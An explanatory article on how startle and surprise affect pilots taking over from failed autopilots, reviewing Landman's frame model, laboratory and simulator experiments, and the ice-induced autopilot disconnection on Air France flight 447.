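# Startle, surprise and degraded takeover when automation fails in an emergency

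## Startle, surprise and taking over from automation

Startle is a very fast bodily reaction to a sudden event, like the jump at a slammed door. Surprise is a slower reaction to an unexpected event, and it makes a person look for an explanation. Aviation researchers study both because either can interfere when a pilot has to take over from automation that has stopped working. The same handover happens in partly automated cars, in control rooms, and wherever people supervise AI systems that can fail.

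The handover is difficult largely because of its timing. Engineers automate what they can foresee and leave the rest to people. In *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landman (2019) writes that the situations automation cannot handle are typically unforeseen and complex, and require quick judgement. These situations may follow a long stretch of automated flight, so pilots must switch suddenly from a passive role to an active one. Pilots may be unable to tell what information the system was using. They may also hesitate to step in because the automation has always worked before, and their manual flying skills may have faded. Landman concludes that the rarity of emergencies can make each one harder to handle.

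*Takeover* means the whole transition from automated to human control: noticing the failure, understanding it, acting, and stabilising the situation.

### How an autopilot works, and how it stops

An autopilot is a feedback loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's attitude (how its nose and wings tilt), heading, altitude and speed. A computer calculates how far each value is from the one the pilots want, motors move the control surfaces to reduce the difference, and the cycle repeats. The simplest autopilots only keep a light aircraft's wings level. Those on airliners can land the plane in near-zero visibility, according to *Autopilot*, an explainer from IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

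AOPA's *How it works*, written for private pilots, explains that an autopilot relies on instruments such as the attitude indicator, so a wrong reading leads to a wrong correction. An autopilot can also hide a fault. If a fault pulls one wing down, the autopilot holds the opposite control and the aircraft flies straight, so the pilots see nothing unusual. When the autopilot stops, so does the correction, and the aircraft begins to roll.

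Pilots can disconnect an autopilot with a button on the control wheel, but it can also disconnect by itself, for instance after a fault in the computers that supply its data. The current American rule for airliners, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires a visible and audible warning for each pilot when the autopilot disconnects, distinct from every other cockpit warning. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) calls for an alert, normally a caution or a warning, if flying by hand after the disconnection could take exceptional skill or alertness.

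A failure that sets off such a warning is an announced failure, while a *silent failure* gives the user no alert. For example, the autopilot might keep steering by a bad reading or drop a function without a sound. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote its autopilot standards in 2006 partly to deal with failures that might give pilots "only subtle clues", according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006). An alarm does little more than alert the pilot that the autopilot has stopped working. The pilot must still work out why, and what the aircraft is now doing.

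The American rule also makes an assumption about time. It forbids dangerous deviations from the flight path after a malfunction, assuming that the pilot starts correcting "within a reasonable period of time", but it doesn't specify how long that is. The limit that matters in an emergency is the *time budget*, the time between the failure of the automation and the last moment at which recovery is possible.

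### Startle

Startle is an involuntary bodily and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, and it may continue as a stress response. It begins with a reflex in which the eyes blink, the head ducks and the shoulders rise. Rivera, Talone and colleagues reviewed the laboratory literature in *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck* and reported that the reflex always begins within 100 milliseconds of a person sensing the stimulus. A mild reflex lasts about 0.3 seconds and a strong one 1 to 1.5 seconds.

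Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, describe two routes through the brain. The fast one runs through the amygdala, a structure that helps to detect threats, and sets off the startle reflex before the person has time to think. The slower one runs through the cortex, takes around half a second, and produces a more careful judgement. The reaction fades quickly if the bang turns out to be harmless, but if the danger is real, the stress response keeps building, raising adrenaline, heart rate and blood pressure.

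The effects of startle on performance outlast the reflex. In the experiments that Rivera and colleagues reviewed, startle disrupted simple movements such as key presses for up to 3 seconds, continuous tracking with a control for up to 10 seconds, and mental arithmetic for 30 to 60 seconds. Landman, citing a report by one of the same experimenters, gives at least 30 seconds for tracking by pilots. The duration of the effect on manual control is therefore less settled than the duration of the reflex.

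### Surprise

Surprise is the reaction to an event that does not fit what a person expected, and it makes them search for an explanation. Rivera and colleagues point out that even the absence of an expected stimulus can cause surprise, so it does not require a loud noise. They quote a pilot who checked the collision-warning display for other aircraft and found, "to my surprise", that it showed none.

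Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. In an older laboratory study described in the same review, Paul Ekman and colleagues told people exactly when a blank pistol shot would come. The warning eliminated the surprise but only weakened the startle reflex. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) designed flight simulator scenarios to separate the two reactions. In one, the pilots had read a weather report of thunderstorms and were coming in to land at night when lightning struck the aircraft, with a bright flash and loud thunder. In another, the main flight display went black at 600 feet, leaving the pilots with a backup display and the view outside.

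The 26 pilots' ratings were roughly what Chen and colleagues had planned. The pilots rated the lightning relatively high on startle and low on surprise, and the blank display the reverse. The lightning surprised them somewhat more than the researchers had intended, perhaps because a storm forecast does not give the exact time of a strike. A false stall warning, with a loud alarm and a shaking control column, scored relatively high on both. The alarm that sounds when an autopilot disconnects may well startle and surprise pilots too.

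Official definitions do not clearly separate startle from surprise. In *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, Masson (2026) quotes the European guidance, which defines startle as a set of reactions to "an unexpected event" and so makes unexpectedness part of startle. Landman disagrees with this because, although unexpectedness strengthens a startle, film audiences jump hardest after tension has been building for a while, when they know something is coming.

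The distinction between startle and surprise matters for training. If startle causes most of the impairment, instructors might teach pilots to relax, or expose them to shocks until they react less. If surprise causes most of it, pilots need help making sense of situations that seem inexplicable. Landman's project began under the title "Inducing startle response in flight crew", but its emphasis later moved to surprise. Masson, too, now describes surprise alone as the more significant of the two in operations.

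### Being the backup

*Automation surprise* is the surprise a user feels when automation does something they did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. It can occur without any malfunction. *Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025) describes it as a mismatch between the pilot's mental model and the automation's behaviour, though researchers disagree about how such mismatches arise.

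Supervisors are *out of the loop* when they have lost track of what the automation is doing because they were watching it rather than doing the task. When a wing is dragging, a pilot monitoring an autopilot sees a steady display, whereas a pilot flying by hand feels the drag through the controls. *Workload* is the demand that current tasks place on a person's attention and memory. A pilot can have a high workload without being startled, surprised or out of the loop.

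The worst case is a *common cause*, where one event makes the automation fail and also makes the human less able to take over. Bad weather is the standard example in aviation. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected while the crew were already avoiding storms.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters. The chance of losing both the automation and the human backup is the chance that the automation fails, multiplied by the chance that the person fails *given that the automation has failed*. Say that an autopilot gives up on one flight in 1,000, and that a rested, unhurried pilot mishandles one takeover in 100. If the two kinds of failure were independent, both would happen on one flight in 100,000. Now suppose that the autopilot mostly gives up in storms, and that in a storm the pilot mishandles one takeover in five. The figure becomes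 one flight in 5,000, which is twenty times worse, although neither the autopilot nor the pilot has changed. (The numbers are invented. The point is that a pilot's success rate in calm conditions is the wrong one to multiply by.)

### The model of Landman and colleagues

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines startle, surprise and stress in one conceptual model of how pilots respond to unexpected events. The model is a diagram of boxes and arrows, with no equations or predicted times. Landman's 2019 thesis includes a slightly simpler version.

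The diagram centres on a cycle in which a pilot perceives something, appraises it (judges what it means), selects and carries out an action, and then perceives the result. Appraisal can be fast and almost automatic, or slow and effortful. On an ordinary flight, nearly all of it is fast. For example, when the altitude reads a little low, the pilot pulls up gently and the altitude returns to the intended value.

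The researchers drew the *frame* behind the cycle of perception, appraisal and action. A frame is a working explanation of the situation, built from experience, that guides what a person looks at and does. A pilot with a frame for "normal descent on autopilot" knows which instruments to check, what they should show, and which small fluctuations to ignore. The researchers kept the frame outside the cycle because people can still see and act without a fitting one, although they find it much harder.

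If a stimulus seems threatening enough during fast appraisal, the pilot startles and looks more closely at whatever caused the startle. If the cause is obvious, as with lightning in a storm, appraisal stays fast and the cycle continues. The startle still raises the pilot's stress, and a threat that persists will raise it further.

Surprise begins when the pilot perceives something that conflicts with the frame. The conflict has to pass a threshold, since people easily miss a faint signal of something they consider unlikely. The pilot then begins slow appraisal, a deliberate effort to find the source of the mismatch. If a speed reading suddenly drops, for example, the pilot may decide that they misread it and keep the frame. They may accept the reading and add a detail to the frame, such as a gust. Or they may have to conclude that none of the speed readings can be right and that the flight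 is no longer a normal one, which requires *reframing*, meaning that they replace the frame. The researchers put another threshold before reframing, because people tend to avoid concluding that their whole picture is wrong.

A pilot who gives up one frame without finding another can no longer make sense of the readings as a whole, and reacts to one thing after another instead of planning ahead.

Stress does the most harm at this stage, according to the model. Slow appraisal and reframing depend on working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold and use at one time, and on moving attention between tasks. Stress reduces the capacity for both. It also draws attention to whatever looks threatening, at the expense of goals and plans, so a pilot may stare at one warning light when they should be comparing three instruments. People under stress also strongly prefer familiar,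 simple answers, even when the evidence in front of them contradicts those answers. Finding that one's frame does not work is stressful too, which can make reframing even harder.

An incident near Brisbane in 2013 shows how a frame can go wrong. The crew of a Boeing 737 noticed that the autopilot was climbing when it should not have been. Someone had earlier selected a mode by mistake, and the crew disconnected that mode. Later the aircraft began to bank left because the rudder was slightly off centre and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that the autopilot was off. Landman suggests that the explanation they had just used was the easiest to recall.

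In Chen's reconstruction from the investigators' report, the captain of Loganair flight 6780 seems to have made the reverse mistake in December 2014. Lightning struck the aircraft, a Saab 2000, at 2,000 feet on its approach to Sumburgh. The captain began to climb, apparently believing that the strike had disconnected the autopilot, as a strike had in a simulator exercise on the older Saab 340. He had 4,640 hours on that type and 143 on the Saab 2000. The autopilot was still on and commanding a return to 2,000 feet, and on this aircraft pulling on the controls did not override it. A caution message and chimes signalled the conflict, but he did not act on them. The aircraft reached 4,000 feet, pitched down and descended at up to 9,500 feet per minute. It recovered at 1,100 feet, after a computer fault happened to switch the autopilot off.

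These are explanations after the fact. Flight recorders show what the aircraft did and when, but what the captain believed must be inferred from that. Chen presents the accounts of the pilots' states of mind only as plausible reconstructions. In the Loganair case, startle from the thunder, a wrong frame from earlier training, and overload from fighting the controls could each have produced much the same record.

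### Which links rest on evidence

Much of the diagram brings together earlier work in psychology, including the perceptual cycle, the theory of frames, the account of surprise as a mismatch and the evidence on stress. Experiments, mostly outside aviation, had linked anxiety to weaker working memory, slower switching between tasks and poorer filtering of irrelevant information. Other studies had found that people cling to their first explanation.

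The researchers connect these pieces by proposing that reframing is especially vulnerable to startle and stress. The summary of Landman's thesis says that stress "hypothetically interferes" with reframing. The paper also calls the threshold for surprise an assumption, and nobody has said how large a mismatch must be to cross it. Later simulator experiments tested only some of these links.

There is also a dispute about whether panic or confusion comes first. Some trainers explain confusion in the cockpit as an "amygdala hijack", in which emotion overwhelms reason, and Masson uses the phrase. Landman accepts it as a way to introduce the subject to pilots but thinks it gets the usual order wrong. In many accidents the crew seem to have underestimated the problem at first and shown signs of panic only after they had failed to make sense of it. If so, calming a pilot down is not enough, because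 a calm pilot can still have the wrong frame. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a handful of accident reports, and the order of someone's mental states is the hardest thing to recover from them.

By the end of the thesis, Landman had found faults in the diagram. It does not separate a momentary picture ("we are banking left") from lasting knowledge ("this is how an aircraft behaves on one engine"). Stress might also belong elsewhere in the diagram, as something that weakens the influence of frames on perception and action. Chen adds that the model leaves out how a person arrives at a frame, and that it shows a single cycle although people may be weighing several explanations at once.

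### A takeover, second by second

The model doesn't include time, but it is easy to add. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an airliner is descending through cloud at night when ice blocks its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft starts a slow roll. After 40 seconds, the roll will have become a dive too steep to recover from, so the pilots have a time budget of 40 seconds. The takeover succeeds if the time to notice, the time to reframe, and the time to act and stabilise add up to less than that.

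| Seconds spent on | Quiet flight, with alarm | Busy flight, with alarm | Busy flight, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Reframing | 12 | 22 | 22 |
| Acting and stabilising | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 24 | 43 | 58 |
| Left from a budget of 40 | 16 | −3 | −18 |

On the quiet flight, the pilot flinches at the alarm and looks up. They first think somebody has knocked the disconnect button, but that doesn't explain the speed reading, and it takes them twelve seconds to conclude that the cause is ice. They level the wings, set a pitch and power they know to be safe, and check that the aircraft holds steady.

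On the busy flight the fault is the same, but the icy weather that caused it has also given the pilot a change of route, a radio call and a checklist to handle. Noticing takes longer because the alarm sounds during the call. Reframing takes longer because the new route and the half-finished checklist still occupy working memory, and acting takes longer because other alerts keep interrupting. The pilot runs out of time by three seconds without making a blunder at any stage.

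Real takeover times can fall in this range. US Airways flight 1549 lost almost all thrust after hitting a flock of birds in January 2009. The captain took control about 12 seconds after the strike, according to Chen, although the crew could see and hear the failure.

The 2026 simulator study gives some support for the effect of workload. While flying, the pilots also listened to spoken numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even. Chen and colleagues found that responses were 257 milliseconds slower when an engine failed than during a normal take-off, after adjusting for how startled and surprised the pilots said they were. Two other faults that needed correcting by hand, a stuck wing flap and shifting cargo, slowed responses by 131 and 137 milliseconds. These delays in a side task suggest that flying a damaged aircraft by hand uses up mental capacity, but they do not show how much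 longer a takeover would last.

Adding up three steps is also a simplification, because people act before they understand, and their early actions change the time available. A pilot who levels the wings at once, before having any theory of the fault, may turn 40 seconds into several minutes, while one who pulls hard because of a wrong frame may cut them to 15. The time runs from the failure, so without an alarm, half of it is gone before the pilot notices anything wrong.

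## Experiments with pilots in laboratories and flight simulators

Only experiments can show how many seconds startle and surprise add to a takeover. The earliest ones used loud noises and simple laboratory tasks, because it is hard to stage a frightening emergency for volunteers who know they are safe. Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone ran several of these experiments at the FAA's medical institute in Oklahoma City. In *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, Thackray (1988) argued that a sudden loud noise is a reasonable substitute for the "shock phase" of an emergency, when a person tries to do something at once, because the noise is unexpected, makes the heart race and briefly feels like fear. Noise experiments do not reproduce the later phase of a continuing emergency, when the person begins to judge whether they can cope and may panic if they see no way out.

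### How long a loud noise disturbs performance

In the simplest experiment of this kind, Sternbach asked people to press a button as soon as they heard a gunshot. Their average response time was about 0.95 seconds, with a range from 0.13 to 3.26 seconds. The slowest people had larger rises in heart rate and blood pressure than the fastest. One of them said afterwards, "I knew I was supposed to do something, but I couldn't think of it".

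Startle can disrupt steering for longer than the reflex itself lasts. In *Recovery of motor performance following startle*, Thackray and Touchstone (1969) trained thirty people on a tracking task, which requires constant small corrections with a control, then played a 115-decibel burst of noise without warning two minutes into a half-hour session and again halfway through. Errors peaked in the first five seconds and were still above normal ten seconds after the noise. Since the startle reflex lasts 1.5 seconds at most, the later errors probably came from the slower bodily arousal that follows it.

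Other researchers found that tracking recovered within two or three seconds. Thackray suggests that his own task may have been harder, or his measure of error finer. He and Touchstone later reexamined their data and found that the worst of the disruption had also occurred within two or three seconds.

Startle disrupts mental work for longer. In an experiment by Vlasak that Thackray reviews, people subtracting numbers in their heads did worse for 30 seconds after a startling noise. In experiments by Woodhead, people matching symbols did worse for 17 to 31 seconds.

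*Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1983) describes an experiment closer to a real takeover. Thirty students watched a simulated air traffic control display for an hour. Then the aircraft on the screen stopped moving, a red light came on and a noise sounded behind them. The students had to turn in their chairs and start a different task, pressing one of four keys to match a number on a small display. Half heard a 104-decibel burst, and the other half heard a moderate 67-decibel one, which surprised them without startling them.

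The two groups took almost the same time on average to make their first key press, 2.91 seconds after the loud noise and 2.84 after the quiet one, but the variance of the response times was 2.6 times as large in the startled group. Video recordings showed that nearly everyone who heard the quiet noise turned round slowly and began. Everyone who heard the loud one flinched, and then some students sat dazed while others got to work very fast. When people have a fixed time to take over, the slowest responses matter more than the average, because the slowest people are the ones who run out of time.

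The startled students also pressed more wrong keys in the first minute, 3.14 on average against 1.86. But they had already made more errors in the last minute of practice, 2.07 against 1.36, so more than half of the gap existed before the loud noise (though the gap in practice could have been chance). Thackray and Touchstone counted these errors only for the minute as a whole. The 60 seconds that reviews give as the upper limit for impaired thinking is therefore the length of the counting period, and doesn't show that anyone was still impaired at the end of it. The periods of 17 to 31 seconds have better support.

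The noise affected some people much more than others. In the tracking experiment, the worst-affected third made nearly twice as many errors after the noise as before, while the least-affected third barely changed. People who did badly after one noise also tended to do badly after the other. Those who were less skilled beforehand were generally affected more. Thackray thought this suggested that training might help, although less skilled people may differ from others in ways that training doesn't change.

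### Familiar emergencies without warning

When the right response is obvious, unexpectedness alone adds little delay. In another experiment that Thackray describes, a buzzer beside secretaries' typewriters sounded once or twice a week for six months, and the secretaries had to press a button in response. In the first month they took about 0.8 seconds to press it, a third longer than when they knew the buzzer was coming.

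In an emergency, pilots usually have to recognise what is happening and then recall the right procedure. Ordinary training can leave out the recognition, because a pilot who arrives for a session on engine failures already knows that an engine is going to fail.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how pilots respond to emergencies they do not expect. They put 18 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies that airlines regularly train for: a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. (In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Wind shear is an abrupt change in the wind.) The pilots faced each emergency both in the familiar form used in training and unexpectedly. They took longer to respond to the unexpected versions and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. The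 researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2014) compared different ways of simulating a full stall in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, first with test pilots and then with airline pilots. The airline pilots struggled when a stall took them by surprise. But the researchers had no comparison with an expected stall, so the difficulty could have come from the stall itself.

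*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, by Landman, Groen and colleagues, describes a 2017 experiment with twenty airline pilots who averaged nearly 7,000 flying hours. The pilots first practised recovering from stalls and other upsets. Each then went through the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. A strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator secretly adjusted the controls to raise the nose.

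The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would come as they crossed a landmark. To make the other stall a surprise, they misled the pilots by saying that the second half of the session would be about illusions of balance, and included questions about such illusions in the opening questionnaire. As the pilots approached a landmark where they expected to begin a gentle climb, an experimenter asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttles. The stall began while they were looking down. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first, and the other half had it second.

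The researchers checked four steps of the recommended recovery in the simulator's recordings.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall (of 20) | Pilots who did it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Lower the nose first | 16 | 6 |
| Push down promptly and long enough to stop the stall warning returning | 10 | 5 |
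| Use the trim, which helps to hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

No pilot completed more steps when surprised than when prepared. Completion fell most for lowering the nose first, the most important step in the recovery. Average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, and the aircraft lost about 12 per cent more height. All the pilots still recovered, and none came near a dangerous limit.

This is the best evidence that surprise makes trained pilots worse at a known procedure, but it doesn't fully isolate surprise. The pilots were looking away from their instruments when the surprise stall began, and Landman and colleagues warn that this probably affected response time and height loss. Looking away is a weaker explanation for the missed steps, because a pilot who looks up late can still lower the nose first. Pilots also rated the surprise stall as more startling than the expected stall (4.3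 out of 10 against 1.2), although the difference in surprise was much larger (8.4 against 1.4). Anxiety did not rise significantly, and heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute in both conditions.

Many pilots missed steps even when they expected the stall, so they had not fully mastered the procedure. The researchers could not rule out that better training would prevent surprise from disrupting it. The pilots also judged their own confusion poorly. They completed fewer than half as many steps in the surprise stall as in the expected one, but when asked whether they had known at once how to respond, they gave only slightly less positive answers for the surprise stall.

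### Startle in the simulator

Martin and colleagues (2016) exposed pilots to a startling event during a simulated approach and found that they took longer to respond. According to Landman and colleagues, the pilots did not also have to deal with a surprising event. The delay is therefore better evidence about startle than about the effort of working out what has gone wrong.

Kinney and O'Hare (2020) exposed pilots to an unexpected event in flight and measured their physiological responses and flying performance. The pilots' heart rates rose, their pupils widened, they scanned the instruments and the scene less, and their performance fell. Diarra and colleagues count this among the few aviation studies to have examined startle with physiological measurements. But an unexpected event can cause startle, surprise and extra work at once, and any of these can raise heart rate.

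### Separating startle, surprise and the work of flying

Chen and colleagues tried to measure each of these causes separately. Twenty-six professional pilots, 14 of them captains, flew alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot flew eight short circuits around a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Two of the flights were normal, and six included an event such as the lightning strike or the blank display.

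During each flight the pilots also did the odd-or-even listening task. They heard a number through the headset every 2.5 seconds, from shortly before the event until 28 seconds after it, and answered with a thumb button on the controls. The researchers told them to always put flying first, so a late answer doesn't necessarily mean the pilot flew badly.

After each flight, the pilots rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements about startle, such as "It made me physically flinch", and five about surprise, such as "I did not see it coming". The averages are below. The slowdown is measured against each pilot's own speed while parked on the runway.

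| Event | Startle (1–5) | Surprise (1–5) | Slowdown (milliseconds) | Change in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 460 | −30 |
| Stuck wing flap | 2.6 | 4.2 | 330 | −13 |
| Shifting cargo | 2.6 | 4.1 | 330 | −13 |
| False stall warning | 2.9 | 4.3 | 290 | −10 |
| Blank main display | 2.1 | 3.9 | 170 | −2 |
| Lightning | 3.3 | 3.4 | 120 | −5 |
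| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 130 | −2 |
| Normal landing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90 | −2 |

Lightning was the most startling event on average, but it slowed the pilots no more than a normal take-off did. The three events at the top of the table were less startling, but they required the pilots to correct the aircraft's movement by hand, which clearly slowed them more than startle did.

To look for a smaller effect of startle behind this large one, the researchers fitted a model:

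*slowdown = a × startle rating + b × surprise rating + an amount for the event + an amount for the pilot*

The amount for the event accounts for how an event such as an engine failure affects pilots in general, and the amount for the pilot accounts for some people being slower throughout. This leaves a comparison between pilots who reacted differently to the same event.

The estimate of *a* was 49 milliseconds. If two otherwise similar pilots have the same engine failure and one rates it a point more startling, that pilot will answer about that much later. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure probably lies between 15 and 83 milliseconds. Going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add about 200 milliseconds, less than the estimated 257 milliseconds added by the engine failure itself.

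For surprise, *b* was 2 milliseconds per point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is fairly precise, as its margin of error makes an effect of more than about 25 milliseconds per point unlikely. But it reflects only differences between pilots in the same event. If an engine failure surprises everybody and slows everybody down, the model attributes the whole delay to the engine failure. Surprise ratings also varied little within events. For the false stall warning, nearly everyone gave a rating close to the average of 4.3.

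Across the eight events, the more surprising ones slowed the pilots more, with a correlation of 0.72. Chen and colleagues treat this as exploratory, because eight events are very few and the surprising ones also tended to require more work. The blank display and the lightning are perhaps the fairest pair to compare, since neither moved the aircraft and both flights began in the air, like the normal landing. Compared with that landing, the blank display added 80 milliseconds and the lightning added 30. This suggests that surprise had a larger effect than startle, although the blank display also gave the pilots more work because they had to read a backup display.

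The researchers suggest that their events may have been too simple to need much reframing. This seems likely, because a pilot whose display goes black can see at once that it has failed. Conflicting readings from several instruments would be a far better test, but none of the eight flights included them.

After every event, pilots were slowest to answer the first number, and some missed it altogether. They soon recovered after the lightning and the blank display, but they stayed slow for the whole 28 seconds after the three events that needed correcting by hand. They also stayed slow during the false stall warning, which needed no correction, possibly because the alarm went on sounding. A shock therefore delays a pilot for a few seconds if it ends and leaves nothing to do, but continuing work or noise can occupy the pilot for as long as it lasts.

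The engine failure reduced the share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points compared with a normal take-off, but neither startle nor surprise had a detectable effect on it. More experienced pilots slowed down less across the events. They were also older, so the experiment can't separate the effects of experience and age, but age seems unlikely to explain why they slowed down less.

### Does startle impair thinking?

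In *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) expected startle to impair thinking but found no impairment. Their 34 volunteers, mostly students, did sums on a screen for 25 minutes. In the easy version, they compared each answer with 50. In the hard version, they compared it with the answer from two sums earlier, so they had to hold several numbers in mind while calculating.

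Ten sounds interrupted the participants at unpredictable moments. Six were loud (95 decibels), either a burst of noise or the crash of a falling metal bar, and four were soft beeps. The researchers scored the three sums after each sound for speed and accuracy combined. Scores on the easy sums did not differ between loud and soft sounds, but scores on the hard sums were slightly better after the loud ones.

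This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that startle simply interrupts thought. *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses* (Sehlström et al., 2022) discusses research suggesting that people need time to resume an interrupted task, depending on its complexity. If startle were simply an interruption, performance on the hard sums should have suffered most.

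To explain the disagreement with their own result, Chen and colleagues suggest that people can compensate for the startle in a laboratory, where they don't feel threatened and have only one task to protect, but not in a demanding and threatening situation.

The lack of threat is not a very convincing reason, because pilots in a simulator also know they are safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their pilots were probably less startled than they would have been in a real emergency. Schwartz and colleagues did not ask their volunteers how startled they felt, so we cannot compare the two groups on this. Judging by their faces and movements, 65 per cent of the volunteers startled at least once.

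The number of tasks is a better candidate. A person with one task can put all their effort into it, but a pilot told to put flying first will do worse on the listening task, which is the task Chen and colleagues measured. An experiment by Duchevet and colleagues (2025) is useful here because it combined several tasks with no threat. Their 45 volunteers, who did not need flying experience, had to watch gauges, track a target, follow radio instructions and manage fuel pumps on a computer. Some heard a loud noise they knew was coming, others saw the colours of the screen suddenly invert, and a third group had both at once.

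In the 15 seconds afterwards, the groups that heard the noise made more mistakes with the radio instructions than they had earlier, but the group that only saw the colours invert did not. So startle can impair performance even without danger, at least when people have several things to do. The evidence isn't strong, however, because a direct comparison of the noise-only and inverted-screen groups found no significant difference, and no group became slower at correcting the gauges.

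Having a single task can't be the whole explanation either, because performance also dropped on Vlasak's subtraction and Woodhead's symbol matching, which were single tasks. Schwartz and colleagues propose that their sounds caused only moderate stress, which made people try harder. They point out that after the first loud sound, the volunteers may have partly expected the next five.

A 1965 experiment by Thackray fits this idea well. He asked people to move a control stick as soon as they heard any sound. The first sound was a 120-decibel blast, and they took 0.89 seconds on average to respond. After fifty quiet tones, he played the blast again, and they took 0.42 seconds. The people whose bodies reacted most strongly to the first blast were the slowest to respond to it, but with the second blast, which participants found less startling, a stronger bodily reaction went with a faster response.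 The fifty extra turns at the task must account for some of the improvement in speed, but practice doesn't obviously explain why the relationship reversed.

The two recent experiments also differ in whether they can establish cause. Schwartz and colleagues decided at random when each person heard a loud or a soft sound, so the sound must have caused the difference on the hard sums. Chen and colleagues could not assign levels of startle and relied on ratings that the pilots gave after landing. A pilot who had struggled with the aircraft might both answer slowly and remember the event as more startling. One of the six startle statements, "It immediately caused stress or frustration to me", could describe a difficult engine failure that caused no startle. Some of the 49 milliseconds may therefore be an effect of struggling with the aircraft.

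However, Schwartz and colleagues compared loud sounds only with soft ones, so they could not tell whether sound of any loudness distracts people a little. Anxious people also seemed to do worse on the hard sums after loud sounds, although the sample was too small to be sure.

The experimental results are compatible if startle both distracts people for a few seconds and rouses them to make more effort. With a mild shock and one task, the extra effort can outweigh the distraction. With a stronger shock, or with several tasks, performance is likely to suffer, usually on whatever the person considers least important. This explanation is pieced together from studies that used different people, noises and tasks, and nobody has yet varied all of these in one experiment. None of the simulator experiments found that startle alone left a pilot unable to think for half a minute.

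### Limits of the simulator experiments

Pilots expect trouble in a simulator. Landman and colleagues needed a false story, a misleading questionnaire and a well-timed question to surprise their pilots once. Chen and colleagues tried to surprise theirs repeatedly within a two-hour visit, and every event came during a round of the listening task, which a recorded voice announced. They added decoy rounds to four of the flights to make this pattern less obvious, but alert pilots could still have guessed that an event was coming. Such expectation makes both startle and surprise weaker than on a real flight, so the measured effects are more likely to be too small than too large.

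The samples are also small, mostly between 18 and 34 people. It helps to test each person in every condition, as Landman and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did, but small samples will still miss rare reactions. If one pilot in fifty freezes completely, an experiment with 20 pilots will probably not include one who does. Small samples also tempt researchers to see effects that the data do not yet support. *Evaluating Scenarios That Can Startle and Surprise Pilots* (2020) described differences in performance that were not statistically significant and predicted that more data would make them so.

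Ratings of startle and surprise depend on memory and on how people understand the words. Bodily signals are an alternative, but they are hard to interpret. In the 1983 radar experiment, the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, increased equally after the loud and the quiet noise. Heart rate, however, rose over the first few beats after the loud noise and fell slightly after the quiet one. Working hard at the controls also raises a pilot's heart rate, which may be why Landman and colleagues found the same increase for expected and unexpected stalls. In *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025) address the problem of using such signals to tell the two reactions apart.

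The hardest limitation to overcome in the 2026 experiment is that the need for manual control depended on the event. Every pilot had to correct the engine failure by hand, but none had to correct for the lightning. The 257 milliseconds therefore include the effects of the extra steering, the strangeness of the failure and anything else that engine failures have in common, and no statistical method can separate these effects. Chen and colleagues recommend varying the amount of manual control independently of the event. For instance, half the pilots could experience the blank display in calm air and half in turbulence.

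Finally, these experiments measured only part of a takeover. In both Delft experiments the pilots were already steering by hand when things went wrong, so they were not out of the loop and did not have to take over from an autopilot in an aircraft that was already rolling. The students at the radar screen in 1983 had spent an hour watching a machine before it failed, but they only had to turn round and press four keys, not work out why it had failed or do the task themselves.

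## Air France 447 and the crews who met the same failure

The recorders on Air France flight 447 captured the crew's failed takeover from the automation from start to finish. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later it hit the Atlantic, and everyone died.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from recorders that lay on the seabed, 3,900 metres down, for almost two years. They held about 1,300 kinds of flight data and two hours of cockpit sound. The recorded times are accurate to a fraction of a second.

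### How ice removed the autopilot and the speed readings

A pitot probe is a small forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers calculate the aircraft's speed by comparing this with the pressure of the still air around it. The A330 has three pitot probes, each supplying a separate speed calculation, and heaters to keep them free of ice. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, lowering the measured pressure and the speed reading. The blockage generally clears after a minute or two.

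In BEA's example, a blocked probe on an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet could make the speed reading fall from 272 knots to 97, although the aircraft had not slowed down. The altitude reading would also fall by about 300 feet, because the computers use the speed reading to correct it.

The autopilot needs at least two speed readings that agree. On flight 447 the probes iced up within seconds of each other, so the autopilot disconnected. The autothrust, which controls engine power, disconnected about three seconds later.

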